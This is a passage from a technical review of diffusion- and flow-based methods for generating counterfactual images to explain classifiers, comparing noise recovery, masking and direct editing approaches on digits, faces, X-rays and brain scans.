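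Copies and fresh samples then serve as baselines for the scores. Vishnubhatla and colleagues exclude a method's identity score (its closeness to the original) from the ranking if its effectiveness is in the lowest quarter of the range between the two baselines. For baldness, copies had an F1 score of 0.007 and fresh samples 0.700, so a method needed about 0.18 for its identity score to be ranked.

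The fifth check removes the target model from the guidance. Väth and colleagues replaced it with a network with random weights and kept DVCE's robust model. The random network never predicted the requested class, but five trained classifiers detected the class in 14% to 23% of the images. When they also removed the robust model, this fell to between 0% and 4%, so the robust model caused nearly all of the visible class change.

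One recommended check is to discard images that the target model does not assign to the requested class. This would remove every image made with the random network. It would not help with a competent target model, which would assign any convincing picture of the class to that class. For LDCE, the corresponding check is to generate images guided only by the diffusion model's class direction.

### Testing an explanation on new photographs

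The last check treats a generated image as a source of hypotheses and tests them on photographs that no generator has touched. Farid and colleagues did this for ResNet-50. They took ImageNet photographs that it had misclassified and used LDCE-txt to change them until it gave the correct class. The changes suggested three causes of error:

- Young bald eagles don't yet have the white head and tail of adults.
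- Painted wooden spoons look like maracas.
- Closed-toe sandals look like running shoes.

Farid and colleagues first tried to create test images with InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits pictures by following written instructions, but it often failed to do so. They then collected 50 photographs from the internet for each suspected cause. ResNet-50 misclassified 88% of the young eagles, 74% of the painted spoons and 48% of the closed-toe sandals.

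They split each set of 50 into 25 training and 25 test images. For each type of error, they retrained only the last layer of ResNet-50, using the ImageNet training data together with the 25 new images. They report that errors on the test images fell by 40%, 32% and 16%. These are probably percentage points, since they exactly match 10, 8 and 4 of 25 images.

The study shows that ResNet-50 often fails on these kinds of photographs, and that the explanations led the researchers to look for them. This is stronger evidence than a flip rate because neither the diffusion model nor the guidance influenced the new images. The retraining also suggests that the earlier layers already contained enough information to correct some of the errors.

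It is less clear that the named features cause the errors. Young eagles differ from adults in more than the head and tail, and Farid and colleagues give no error rates for comparable photographs of adult eagles, plain spoons and open sandals. When retrained on 25 young eagles, the last layer could also have learned any other feature they share. A paired test, such as photographing the same spoon before and after painting it, would be more specific. Jeanneret and colleagues came closer to this when they checked ACE using photographs of one person with and without a frown.

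The study also leaves open whether the noising step amounts to abduction. The young bird in the photograph is already a bald eagle, so an intervention that set its species to "bald eagle" would change nothing. The white head concerns ResNet-50's output, not the bird's species. The test did not depend on preserving the individual bird either, since a newly generated eagle with a white head could have suggested the same hypothesis.

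## Improving the recovered noise

Of the noising procedures compared so far, only DDIM inversion with the factual label can amount to abduction. But the noise map it recovers is only the starting point of the denoising, so in practice later steps can drift away from the individual case. Strong guidance also pulls the image off the path that the inversion took. Rasal and colleagues respond by recovering more from the image than a noise map.

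### Spatial, semantic and dynamic abduction

**Spatial abduction** means inversion with the label. It produces a noise map u that is the same size as the image and mainly encodes low-level structure. Diff-SCM allows the image only one discrete cause, but spatial abduction allows several causes, including continuous ones such as stroke thickness.

**Semantic abduction** adds a short code z for high-level content. An encoder network computes z from the image as 8 numbers for a digit or 32 for a 64×64-pixel face. The denoiser receives z at every step, so z continues to influence the image after the starting noise has been transformed. Rasal and colleagues train the encoder and denoiser together. A penalty keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, which limits how much information z can hold. To edit an image, the method computes z, inverts the image with z and the factual causes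 to get u, and denoises u with the same z and the new causes.

The encoder takes only the image as input, not its causes, an omission Rasal and colleagues criticise in other methods. If z stored the value 2.5 in the scalar example, the denoiser could return 2.5 whatever class one requested, which would give perfect composition and no effectiveness. Rasal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the required independence between z and the causes. Instead, they choose the length of z and the strength of the penalty so that the causes still control the image.

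Their digit experiments suggest that some information does leak. In the Morpho-MNIST model with four causes, adding z without guidance cut the composition error from 0.0056 to 0.0014. But when they changed the digit, adding z lowered the share of images with the requested digit from 96.3% to 83.0%. It also raised the average error in stroke thickness, which should have stayed the same, from 3.1% to 7.4%.

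**Dynamic abduction** deals with the drift that guidance causes. The methods here use classifier-free guidance:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + ω · [ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)],

where c contains z and the causes, ω is the guidance scale and ∅ is a guidance token, a placeholder that stands for "no information". Inversion uses no guidance, so the two paths differ even in a null edit. To correct this, dynamic abduction fits a separate token for each noise level:

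1. Invert the factual image and store every intermediate image.
2. Start from the noise map and take one guided denoising step with the factual causes.
3. Compare the result with the stored image at that level, and adjust the token by one gradient step to reduce the squared difference.
4. Carry the adjusted token to the next level and repeat until no noise is left.
5. Return to the noise map and denoise it with the new causes and the fitted tokens.

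Rasal and colleagues combine the three parts into one posterior for the exogenous noise, written here as e:

p(e | x, pa) ≈ q(z | x) · δ(u − h⁻¹(x, z, pa)) · ∏_t δ(∅_t − ∅_t*).

Here pa stands for the image's causes (its "parents" in the graph), h⁻¹ is the inversion, ∅_t* is the fitted token for level t, and δ puts all probability on a single value. The code z should preserve a person's general appearance, and u should preserve the spatial structure. The tokens should preserve what guidance would otherwise distort, such as the background, hairstyle and skin tone.

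The last factor is not really a posterior, because the model's prior for each token puts all probability on the ordinary token ∅, and conditioning on evidence cannot give probability to any other value. Fitting the tokens is better understood as a numerical correction for guidance than as inference about the case.

It helps to work out what perfectly fitted tokens would do. For a guided null edit to follow the inversion path, the prediction with the token must equal the prediction with the factual condition c_F. If this held everywhere, guidance towards a new condition c' would become

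ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t, c_F) + ω · [ε_θ(x_t, t, c') − ε_θ(x_t, t, c_F)].

Where the edit should not affect the image, the two predictions in the bracket agree, so guidance changes nothing. Elsewhere, guidance exaggerates the contrast between the old and new causes. In the scalar example, every null edit would be exact, but editing 2.5 towards class 0 at scale 3 would give −9.5 instead of the correct −1.5. Ordinary guidance gives −2.68.

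The method takes only one gradient step per level, so its tokens probably fall well short of this ideal, but the calculation may still explain why Rasal and colleagues found that effectiveness improved along with identity preservation. The evidence for dynamic abduction is fairly thin. It consists of a test on 200 face images and printed examples for which they tuned the gradient step size image by image. The method takes about three minutes per image, apparently about as long as the other two versions need for a batch of 128.

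### The retest of Diff-SCM

Diff-SCM's 17% success rate on Morpho-MNIST came from its original settings, with 30,000 training steps and a guidance scale chosen by counterfactual latent divergence. The test used a simple model in which the digit is the image's only cause. In an appendix experiment, Rasal and colleagues trained Diff-SCM's diffusion model for 500,000 steps and tried much stronger guidance. They trained their own models for about 390,000 steps, judging by the stated number of epochs and batch size.

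| Method | Guidance scale | Effectiveness | Composition error (× 10⁻²) | Reversibility error (× 10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-SCM, original | as published | 17.02% | 0.41 | 1.31 |
| Diff-SCM, retuned | 10 | 73.83% | 0.61 | 3.92 |
| Diff-SCM, retuned | 20 | 96.00% | 0.95 | 3.94 |
| Diff-SCM, retuned | 30 | 98.73% | 1.22 | 4.42 |
| Spatial | 1.5 | 99.63% | 0.62 | 2.56 |
| Spatial | 3 | 99.95% | 1.92 | 3.42 |
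| Semantic | 1.5 | 97.46% | 0.34 | 2.53 |
| Semantic | 3 | 99.90% | 1.20 | 3.17 |

Most of the gap in effectiveness was therefore due to tuning. The original version's low errors partly reflect how rarely it changed the digit.

A smaller advantage remains after retuning. At a scale of 1.5, spatial abduction is more effective than Diff-SCM at a scale of 30, with half the composition error and a clearly lower reversibility error. Semantic abduction has an even larger advantage over Diff-SCM at a scale of 20. Using the factual label during inversion could explain these results, but so could the methods' different guidance during denoising. Rasal and colleagues attribute the better reversibility to their methods' guidance, which comes from the diffusion model instead of a separate classifier. Combining labelled inversion with Diff-SCM's classifier would distinguish between the two explanations.

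Diff-SCM's classifier probably gives a poor estimate of the gradient. With exact models, classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance would be identical at the same scale, but Diff-SCM needs a scale of 20 or more to do what the other methods do at 1.5.

Diffusion models still preserve the digits less well than an older type of model, the hierarchical variational autoencoder. In the Morpho-MNIST model with four causes, the autoencoder had a composition error of 0.00008, about a seventieth of the error of spatial abduction without guidance. After the digit was changed and then changed back, its error was 0.016, compared with 0.038 for spatial abduction. It produced the requested digit in 95.3% of cases, slightly below the 96.3% for spatial abduction.

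### What stronger guidance costs on faces

Rasal and colleagues added or removed glasses and smiles in CelebA-HQ images. The table shows the results for glasses. The F1 score measures how well a separate classifier finds the requested attribute, and "identity distance" is LPIPS.

| Method | Guidance scale | F1 for glasses | Identity distance | Composition error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | none | 94.1% | 0.119 | 0.034 |
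| Spatial | 2 | 99.1% | 0.171 | 0.130 |
| Spatial | 3 | 99.3% | 0.197 | 0.196 |
| Semantic | none | 93.3% | 0.077 | 0.007 |
| Semantic | 2 | 96.9% | 0.096 | 0.130 |
| Semantic | 3 | 97.7% | 0.107 | 0.174 |

A scale of 2 makes the glasses easier to detect but greatly increases the composition error. The trade-off is particularly poor for spatial abduction when the scale goes from 2 to 3, since the F1 score gains 0.2 points while the composition error rises by half. The classifier is only about 97% accurate on real photographs, so scores of 99% may mean that guidance makes the glasses more obvious than they usually are.

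Without guidance, the semantic code reduces the composition error to about a fifth, but at guidance scale 2 both versions have an error of 0.130. The semantic version still has a much lower identity distance, but Rasal and colleagues measure that distance from the null edit instead of the original photograph. If guidance changes the background in the same way in both images, the change doesn't affect the score. The loss of identity could therefore be larger than the measured distance.

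The effect of guidance also depends on how often the guidance token replaces the causes during training, which is usually in 10% of the examples. Raising this share to 50% for spatial abduction reduced the composition error at scale 2 from 0.130 to 0.090, but it also lowered the F1 score for glasses from 99.1% to 93.9%. Spatial abduction without guidance is a better choice than this setting because it has a similar F1 score and a much smaller composition error.

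### Removing the inversion error

Wu and colleagues concentrate on the numerical error of DDIM inversion, whose steps up and down use different noise predictions. A sampler can avoid this by keeping track of two neighbouring states. Suppose each denoising step has the form

x_{t−1} = a_t · x_{t+1} + b_t · x_t + c_t · ε_θ(x_t, t),

with fixed numbers a_t, b_t and c_t. On the way up, x_{t−1} and x_t are known, so one can compute exactly the same noise prediction and solve the equation for x_{t+1}. This works however inaccurate the network is. In return, one has to store two neighbouring states as the code instead of one.

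Wu and colleagues say that their system, BELM-MDCM, uses an exactly invertible sampler, but they print a different formula. It takes a DDIM-like step with the combined noise prediction 3/2 · ε_θ(x_t, t) − 1/2 · ε_θ(x_{t+1}, t + 1). Because x_{t+1} appears only inside the network, one can't simply solve for it to invert the step. Their proof assumes that both directions use the same noise predictions, but DDIM would also be exactly invertible under that assumption. Whether their inversion is exact therefore depends on which formula their code uses.

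All their experiments use tables of numbers, and they leave images to future work. In one synthetic test, the true average effect of a treatment was 202.29. The complete system's estimate was off by 12.1, and replacing its sampler with DDIM raised the error to 17.7. Two other changes raised the error much more, to 50.9 when they used diffusion models for every variable instead of only the most important ones, and to 64.5 when they removed an additional training loss for predicting the outcome.

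Exact inversion seemed more useful in a test where the outcome depended on the square of the noise. The error for individual treatment effects fell from 1.38 with DDIM to 0.77 with exact inversion. No inversion could have recovered the sign of the noise in this test, so the improvement must have come from reducing other errors.

Wu and colleagues also propose a score for how well a model recovers the true noise. For an exactly invertible model, the score is exp(−δ), where δ is the mean squared error of the recovered noise divided by the mean square of the true noise. Their system scored 0.3679, compared with 0.0065 for the DDIM version, and they present this as proof that it conserves causal information. But 0.3679 is e⁻¹, so δ is 1, which is also the result of guessing zero for every case. The standard deviation over five runs was 0.0000, which makes it more likely that the system did something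 similar.

The same experiment also shows that exact inversion is not enough. A normalising flow, a type of network that is invertible by construction, fitted the data well but had an error of about 442,000 for individual effects, compared with about 1,070 for BELM-MDCM. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can reproduce a distribution without learning the causal mechanism behind it.

This is hard to reconcile with one of their theorems, which states that if the mechanism is invertible and the recovered code is independent of the causes, then the code is equivalent to the true noise. The class-dependent rotations from the discussion of identifiability are a counterexample, because the rotated code is independent of the class but not equivalent to the true noise. For two-dimensional noise, they also assume that the distribution is not rotationally symmetric, but they make no such assumption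 for three or more dimensions, where the same problem arises.

One can also train a model to recover the original image when an edit is reversed. In *Cycle Diffusion Model for Counterfactual Image Generation*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this for brain scans. During training, their model changes a scan's age or sex and then changes it back, and a penalty applies to any difference from the original. They first trained an ordinary diffusion model for 400,000 steps and then added this penalty for 2,000 more. On scans edited to a different age, an age predictor's error fell from 9.7 to 7.9 years, compared with 2.2 years on real scans.

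Huang and colleagues introduced the penalty to preserve individual anatomy, but their scores measure age, sex, realism and variety, not similarity to the original scan.

### Optimal-transport flows on chest X-rays

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues try to select the right mechanism among the many that fit the data by training their model to approximate an optimal-transport map. The model is a continuous flow, which moves noise to images along a learned velocity field. As in the ellipse test, a solver pairs noise draws with nearby data points, and the network learns to move each draw in a straight line to its paired data point. Each training batch contains only images with the same causes, which keeps the noise independent of those causes.

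In that test, an earlier invertible model by Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues had an error of 607%, compared with 2.3% for the ordinary continuous flow. Most of the improvement over the earlier model therefore did not come from the pairing.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues treated sex, race, age and disease as causes of a chest X-ray image. They compared a classifier's AUC on edited images with its AUC on real ones, where a smaller gap is better. For edits of recorded race, the gap was 8.6 points with a hierarchical variational autoencoder and 0.05 with their flow. For edits of disease, the gap was 3.8 points with the autoencoder and 2.3 with the flow. The flow was worse at editing age. An age predictor's error on its edited images differed from the error on real images by 0.84 years, compared with 0.45 years for the autoencoder.

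The flow also preserved other attributes much better. When the edit changed the disease, the gap for race was 16.0 points with the autoencoder and 0.6 with the flow. The flow used no guidance, so this result is more encouraging than a similar score from a strongly guided model.

It is less clear that optimal transport caused the improvement. The version with pairing did better on edits of race, but the ordinary flow did better on edits of disease. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that unrecorded common causes or a poor approximation of optimal transport could explain this. The approximation needs large batches of images with the same causes, which are hard to assemble when a cause is continuous, such as age.

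### Adapting a frozen text-to-image model

The methods above train an image generator for each data set. *Causal-Adapter* instead keeps Stable Diffusion frozen and trains an adapter, a half-size copy of the denoiser whose outputs adjust the frozen network's internal activations.

A separate model predicts each attribute from the attributes that influence it and adds a noise term, so an intervention on age can also change baldness. Each attribute has its own text token, and a learned vector shifts the token according to the attribute's value. A second training loss keeps the tokens of different attributes apart, so that changing one has less effect on the others. For abduction, the method runs DDIM inversion with the adapter and the factual attributes.

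One advantage of the new method is image quality. On CelebA, its FID was 8.2, while the best earlier model in the comparison had 27.9. The LPIPS distance after a null edit fell from 0.122 to 0.017. The method edited beards more successfully than a hierarchical variational autoencoder, but its F1 score after edits of age was lower, at 58.5% against 65.4%.

The comparison with Rasal and colleagues' semantic version uses their results at a guidance scale of 2:

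| Method | F1 for glasses | Reversibility error | Identity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter on a frozen model | 99.3% | 0.049 | 0.084 |
| Semantic, scale 2 | 96.9% | 0.185 | 0.096 |
| Semantic, no guidance | 93.3% | 0.048 | 0.077 |

The last row comes from the earlier paper, and *Causal-Adapter* doesn't include it in the comparison. Without guidance, the semantic version preserves the face about as well as the adapter, but the adapter also makes highly effective edits.

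The accuracy of a counterfactual can depend on the attribute model. In synthetic pictures of a pendulum, a light and a shadow, moving the light gave an error in the shadow's length of 0.051 with the correct causal graph, 0.104 with an incorrect graph and 0.235 without a causal model. The frozen generator can't correct these errors, because it only draws the attribute values it receives.

Printed examples suggest that separating the tokens also helps with unusual combinations. When the plain adapter added a beard to a woman, it also gave her male facial features, whereas the full method produced a woman with a beard. Someone testing a beard classifier would need images of women with beards.

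These results do not make the recovered noise causal. The frozen generator learned from a large collection of images without the causal graph that the adapter uses, and neither training loss gives a reason to think that an image and its true counterfactual have the same noise map. *Causal-Adapter* makes the causal relations between attributes explicit, but identifiability remains an open question for everything else in the image.

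### Comparing the methods and using them on a classifier

| Method | What one has to train | What it recovers | What it strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial abduction | A diffusion model with the causes as input | A noise map | Independence of the code from the causes |
| Semantic abduction | The same, plus an image encoder | A noise map and a short code | Preservation of high-level content |
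| Dynamic abduction | Nothing more, but it fits tokens to each image | The above, plus a token for each noise level | Accuracy of null edits under guidance |
| Exact inversion | A conditional diffusion model | Its code, without step errors | Numerical accuracy |
| Optimal-transport flow | A flow, on batches with equal causes | A noise map | The choice among mechanisms that fit equally well |
| Adapter on a frozen model | An adapter, attribute tokens and a model of the attributes | A noise map of the compressed image | The causal relations between attributes |

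Only the optimal-transport flow addresses which mechanism is correct, and it does so by assumption. The other methods mostly improve how faithfully a fitted model preserves and edits an image.

These methods also all start from an attribute that someone has chosen and labelled. They show what an image would look like with glasses or a different digit, but not why a particular classifier produced its output. Rasal and colleagues suggest that better identity preservation could improve explanations of classifiers, but they don't test this.

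Rasal and colleagues' experiment with mammograms comes close to explaining a classifier. Small skin markers in these images can mislead cancer classifiers, so they tried to remove the markers while holding breast density and cancer status fixed. They succeeded for 95% of the triangular markers and 92% of the circular ones. An explanation would also require comparing a cancer classifier's scores for the edited image and a null edit, as in ImageCFGen, using the same guidance for both. If the score fell when the marker disappeared, the marker probably influenced the decision. The guidance would have to stay weak, because stronger guidance also changed the brightness and the apparent breast density, and the classifier might respond to those changes instead.

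Finding a feature that nobody has suspected requires a search guided by the target model f. A backtracking version could keep the noise map u and the recorded causes fixed and look for the code z' that

minimises ‖z' − z‖² subject to f(G(z', u, pa)) = y',

where G is the denoising process. This would require gradients through all the denoising steps, or a search method that works without them. With only 32 numbers to change, the search would have less room for adversarial patterns than a search over pixels. It would also miss any feature that the encoder leaves out of z, which could easily include something as small as a skin marker.

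## Preserving the image without recovering its noise

The methods described so far keep an image recognisable by computing a noise map from it, or by adding so little noise that much of the image survives. A method can also paste most of the original pixels back, or move the original directly towards the new class without turning it into noise. If these alternatives preserve the image just as well, the step that papers call abduction may be unnecessary.

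### Pasting back the original

MaskDiME, by Guo and colleagues, denoises under the target model's gradients but lets them change only part of the image. At each noise level, it works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the classification loss on the current estimate of the clean image.
2. Select the pixels with the largest gradients, 5% of the image for smiles and 10% for age, and widen the selection slightly. This is the outer mask. The inner mask contains only the strongest half of these pixels, or a quarter on CelebA-HQ.
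3. Take a guided denoising step inside the outer mask. Everywhere else, insert the factual image, noised to the same level.
4. Estimate the clean image in one step. Keep the estimate inside the inner mask and paste factual pixels everywhere else. The next gradient comes from this mixture.

No noise is left at the last step, so the pixels outside the outer mask are exactly those of the factual image. The smaller inner mask is there because the classifier's gradient fades as the image approaches the new class, and the terms that pull the image back towards the original then outweigh that gradient.

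The masks greatly improve FID. Without them, strong guidance on a one-step estimate gave an FID of 15.9 for smiles on CelebA. A fixed mask lowered this to 4.2, and masks recomputed at every step lowered it to 0.71. The flip rate was at least 99.7% in all three cases. Some of this improvement in FID is probably automatic, because FID is lower when images are left largely unedited, a bias that Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

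A mask also helps show which part of the image changed the prediction. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, introduced RCSB, which fixes the editable region before generation starts. They argue that when a method changes a bird's head, its feathers, the branch and even the copyright caption, nobody can tell which change flipped the prediction. If only the head differs, the change in the classifier's output must come from the head. In one of their examples, adding tiger colouring to either the paws or the snout of a cat was enough to change the prediction to "tiger". However, a mask cannot show which property of the region mattered, and the edit inside it could still be an adversarial pattern.

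### Refining at one noise level

MaskDiME still passes through many noise levels. FiRe, a later method by Zeng, Guo and colleagues, adds noise once and makes all its changes at that noise level. It uses a network called Pixel Mean Flow, which turns a noisy image into a clean one in a single step.

FiRe starts with the noised image

Z = (1 − t) · x^F + t · ε,

with t = 0.4. Here t is the weight of the noise, not a step number. In the notation used so far, this corresponds to an α of about 0.69, so the image keeps more signal than in LDCE. The loop then runs as follows:

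1. Find the pixels that most affect the requested class's score in the current clean image, which is the factual image in the first round. Average the gradient over 20 slightly noised copies to steady it.
2. Keep the top 5% of pixels for smiles or 12% for age, discard everything except the largest connected piece, and widen it slightly.
3. Add this piece to a hard mask, which contains every region selected so far. Also make a soft mask from the current piece alone, with blurred edges.
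4. Compute the gradient of a loss that combines the requested class with closeness to the factual image. Use it to change the noisy image inside the hard mask, and reset the rest to the original Z.
5. Predict a clean image from the result in one step.
6. Keep this prediction inside the soft mask and paste the factual image outside it.
7. Stop if the target model gives the requested class a probability of at least 0.85. Otherwise start another round, up to a limit of 15.

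The hard mask has to keep earlier regions because all the changes accumulate in one noisy image. If a region dropped out of the mask, the reset in line 4 would erase a half-finished edit. After the first round, the size of each change grows with the number of rounds and shrinks as the probability approaches 0.85. More than 99% of the successful runs stop within ten rounds.

The table compares FiRe with MaskDiME, with FiRe's result first in each cell. "Attributes changed" is the average number of attributes altered, as measured by a separate classifier.

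| Task | FID | Attributes changed | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, CelebA | 0.69, 0.71 | 1.71, 2.78 | 0.57, 0.87 | 100%, 100% |
| Age, CelebA | 0.73, 0.77 | 1.81, 2.22 | 0.54, 0.79 | 100%, 100% |
| Smile, CelebA-HQ | 1.98, 2.51 | 1.22, 1.41 | 0.62, 0.69 | 99.9%, 99.4% |
| Age, CelebA-HQ | 3.02, 4.43 | 1.46, 1.82 | 0.55, 0.63 | 99.9%, 99.6% |

FiRe's counterfactuals are slightly more realistic and change fewer attributes, but their COUT is lower in every case. Early stopping explains part of the lower COUT. Without it, COUT for smiles on CelebA-HQ rose from 0.62 to 0.66, but FID worsened from 1.98 to 3.47.

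FiRe generates 1,000 explanations in 6.4 minutes, about 3 times faster than MaskDiME and with about 8 times fewer arithmetic operations. These figures exclude training. MaskDiME can reuse an existing diffusion model, while FiRe needs a new network for each data set, which took 20.4 hours to train on four GPUs for CelebA. FiRe saves roughly 13 minutes per 1,000 explanations, so if both methods ran on one such GPU, it would take nearly 400,000 explanations to save as much GPU time as the training used. FiRe compares much better if no diffusion model exists for the data yet.

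Keeping to a single noise level improves image quality less than the masks do. With the same one-step network and no masks, refining through changing noise levels gave an FID of 31.5 for smiles on CelebA-HQ, and staying at one level gave 19.1. Adding FiRe's masks lowered the FID to 4.0. The choice of level still involves the usual compromise between flip rate and image quality. At t = 0.2 the flip rate fell to 87.3%, and at t = 0.8 the FID rose to 12.6.

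### Masks on compressed images

Latent methods need less computation because they work on an autoencoder's codes, but the autoencoder alters fine detail across the whole image. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* acknowledges that no later step can recover detail the encoder has discarded. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem outside the mask by pasting the factual image's pixels back after decoding.

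CLEAR also treats the classifier's gradient differently from LDCE. LDCE removes the parts that conflict with what the diffusion model has learned about the requested class, which lets the generator influence the choice of class features. CLEAR uses a flow model without a class input. At each step, this model predicts a velocity v, which moves the code toward a plausible image. CLEAR compares v with u, the direction in which the classifier's gradient pushes the code. If u partly opposes v, CLEAR splits u into a component along v and a component at right angles to it. It weakens only the component along v, and removes that component entirely once the angle between u and v reaches 120°.

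CLEAR keeps 83% to 89% of the opposing component. For smiles on CelebA-HQ, this gave an FID of 2.18 and a flip rate of 99.6%. Keeping all of the component raised the FID to 4.47, while removing all of it lowered the flip rate to 95.6%. CLEAR needs no additional training. It ran 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME and had a lower FID on all three pairs of ImageNet classes, for example 21.6 against 37.4 for cougars and cheetahs.

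### What a mask assumes

A mask does by hand what the exogenous noise was supposed to do. Suppose an image consists of a part A that the class affects and a part B that it does not:

A = f(Y, U_A), B = g(U_B).

Setting Y to a new value leaves B unchanged, whatever g and U_B are. Copying B's pixels from the factual image therefore gives the same answer as Pearl's three steps, without the abduction step of inferring U_B.

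But this is true only if the mask is in the right place. Drawing a mask means assuming that no causal arrow leads from the class to any pixel outside it. Gradient-based masks are a doubtful basis for this assumption because they show where the target model is sensitive, not what the class affects. In *CLEAR*, Zeng and colleagues warn that exact preservation outside the mask does not show that the mask correctly separates relevant from irrelevant content.

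Inside the mask, the part A still depends on U_A, and FiRe and MaskDiME preserve A only by limiting the noise and penalising changes. The surrounding pixels help a new mouth fit the face, but they do not determine how this particular person would smile.

Masks are poorly suited to changing a person's age. Jeanneret and colleagues observed with ACE that age features cover a wide part of the face, while smiles are mostly local. An older version of a person might have grey hair, looser skin and a different outline. FiRe selects 12% of the pixels for age before widening the mask, so it may add wrinkles around the eyes and leave the hair and neck young. The target model may still classify the image as "old", and the unchanged pixels improve the scores for realism and similarity. The image can therefore be a good explanation of the classification without showing realistically how the person would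 look in old age.

Changes of shape cause similar trouble, because an animal with a larger outline does not fit into a mask drawn around a smaller one. Enlarging the mask helps, but the method has to invent more of the image. Sobieski and colleagues used an inpainting model that had learned to fill at most 30% of an image. When they drew masks around whole animals, they discarded images whose mask covered more than 40%. Effects on distant parts of the image are harder still to handle. In the pictures of a pendulum and its shadow, a mask around the pendulum would leave the shadow where it was.

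### Moving the image directly

Vishnubhatla and colleagues tested a way of changing the whole image without recovering its noise. They took the procedure unmodified from Kulikov, Kleiner and colleagues (2024), in *FlowEdit*, who developed it for editing pictures by text. It needs a flow model, which learns straight paths between images and noise:

z_t = (1 − t) · x + t · ε.

The network V(z_t, t, c) predicts the velocity ε − x along this path, given a condition c such as a text or a set of attributes. For a factual image x with condition c_F and a requested condition c', the procedure is:

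1. Set z = x, and start at a high noise weight t.
2. Draw noise ε and make a noisy copy of the factual image, a = (1 − t) · x + t · ε.
3. Shift this copy by the change made so far, b = a + (z − x).
4. Compute the difference between two predicted velocities, Δ = V(b, t, c') − V(a, t, c_F). Average it over several draws of ε if possible.
5. Lower t by a small amount h, and replace z by z − h · Δ.
6. Return to line 2 until t reaches 0.

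Each velocity is an estimate of the noise minus an estimate of the clean image. Because a and b contain the same noise, the two noise estimates largely cancel, leaving mostly the difference between the clean image predicted under the new condition and the one predicted under the old. The image z moves along that difference and never becomes noisy itself.

Kulikov and colleagues show that inversion followed by regeneration obeys the same equation, except that a is the factual image's own path to its noise map instead of the randomly noised copies used by the direct method. Replacing the path changes which image of the new class each original becomes. To test this without numerical errors, they edited 1,000 generated cat pictures whose starting noise they knew. The direct method's dogs were closer to the original cats than those produced by inversion, with an LPIPS distance of 0.15 against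 0.25, and had a slightly better FID, 51.1 against 55.9.

In the scalar example, the direct method moves 2.5 to exactly −1.5 without computing U = 0.5, assuming a perfect network, small steps, a start at full noise and an average over all draws. The two class distributions have the same shape, so the velocity difference shifts every case by −4. A direct map from old values to new ones can therefore give the correct counterfactual without recovering the noise. But the method would still return −1.5 if the true equation for class 0 were X = −2 − U, and the correct counterfactual would then be −2.5.

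The direct method no longer gives the correct counterfactual when the classes differ in shape. If the equation for class 0 were X = −2 + 2U, the correct counterfactual for 2.5 would be −1, and inversion with the label would find it. The direct method gives about −1.24. Across all cases, its results have a standard deviation of about 1.5 instead of 2, so their distribution is also wrong for the new class. Kulikov and colleagues say their method is a heuristic that is not guaranteed to reach the target distribution exactly.

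*CounterFlow (2026)* trains a flow from one image class to another, with no noise distribution in between. Its experiments cover only the small images of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Why a null edit changes nothing

If the requested condition is the same as the factual one, the direct method returns its input exactly. At the start z = x, so the shift in line 3 is zero and a = b. The network then receives the same image, t and condition twice, so Δ = 0. Therefore z stays equal to x, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. Vishnubhatla and colleagues prove this for any number of steps and noise draws. Inversion leaves a numerical error even when the condition is unchanged.

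The proof does not depend on what the network has learned. A network with random weights would also pass the null-edit test, so passing it is not evidence that the method preserves the right things when it changes an image.

Guidance can also break the guarantee. *DecFlowEdit* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the velocity difference into parts, one of which is proportional to the gap between the guidance scales for the new and old conditions. This part does not vanish in a null edit. FlowEdit's default scales for Stable Diffusion 3 are 13.5 and 3.5, so even an unchanged prompt would alter the image. Equal scales of 1 restore the guarantee but make real edits very weak. *DecFlowEdit* therefore computes the edit at scale 1 to find where it acts, and uses the result as a soft mask for strongly guided edits. This lowered the LPIPS distance in the background by 68–80% compared with FlowEdit.

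*FlowAlign* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2025) guides the edit with the contrast between the new and old conditions. This contrast is zero when the two conditions are equal, so the null edit is exact at any guidance scale. FlowAlign also adds a pull towards the factual image, because FlowEdit draws fresh noise at every step, which makes its path uneven.

### Results on faces

Vishnubhatla and colleagues compared inversion and the direct method on CelebA, using the same frozen Stable Diffusion 3 for both. Each edit switched one attribute to its opposite. The LPIPS columns give the distance between the edited image and the original.

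| Attribute | F1, inversion | F1, direct | LPIPS, inversion | LPIPS, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.856 | 0.866 | 0.369 | 0.078 |
| Male | 0.937 | 0.927 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| No beard | 0.522 | 0.215 | 0.351 | 0.055 |
| Bald | 0.405 | 0.039 | 0.397 | 0.049 |

The strongest evidence for the direct method comes from the results for "young" and "male", where it was about as effective as inversion and stayed far closer to the original. For beards and baldness, the direct method's small distances are much weaker evidence because the edits often failed. Vishnubhatla and colleagues attribute the failure on baldness to the rarity of bald people in the model's training data. That can't be the whole reason, since inversion reached 0.405 with the same model. Causal-Adapter, which trains an adapter on the attributes, reached 0.497.

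They then trained a smaller model from scratch and ran both methods on it. This time the direct method had the higher F1 score for all four attributes, for example 0.674 against 0.539 for "young" when both used 512 network evaluations per image. Its images were also closer to the originals for three of the four. So inversion is not always more effective. But this model returned much the same face for many different people, so it is a poor basis for conclusions about identity.

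Adding FlowAlign's pull towards the original image did not remove the trade-off. For "young", it reduced the LPIPS distance from 0.070 to 0.033 but also reduced the F1 score from 0.674 to 0.420.

### Results on brain scans

The brain-scan study used 273 images, three slices from each of 91 people. The requested edit enlarged the ventricles to the 95th percentile of the data. Both methods used the same frozen model.

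| Measure | Inversion | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the requested change achieved | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| LPIPS after a null edit | 0.0508 | 0.0223 |
| Median LPIPS after the edit | 0.149 | 0.062 |
| LPIPS after editing and undoing | 0.4345 | 0.0470 |
| Unstable outputs | 15 of 273 | 0 of 273 |

The direct method's null edit still has a distance of 0.0223 because the proof applies to the compressed code, and decoding the code does not reproduce the scan perfectly.

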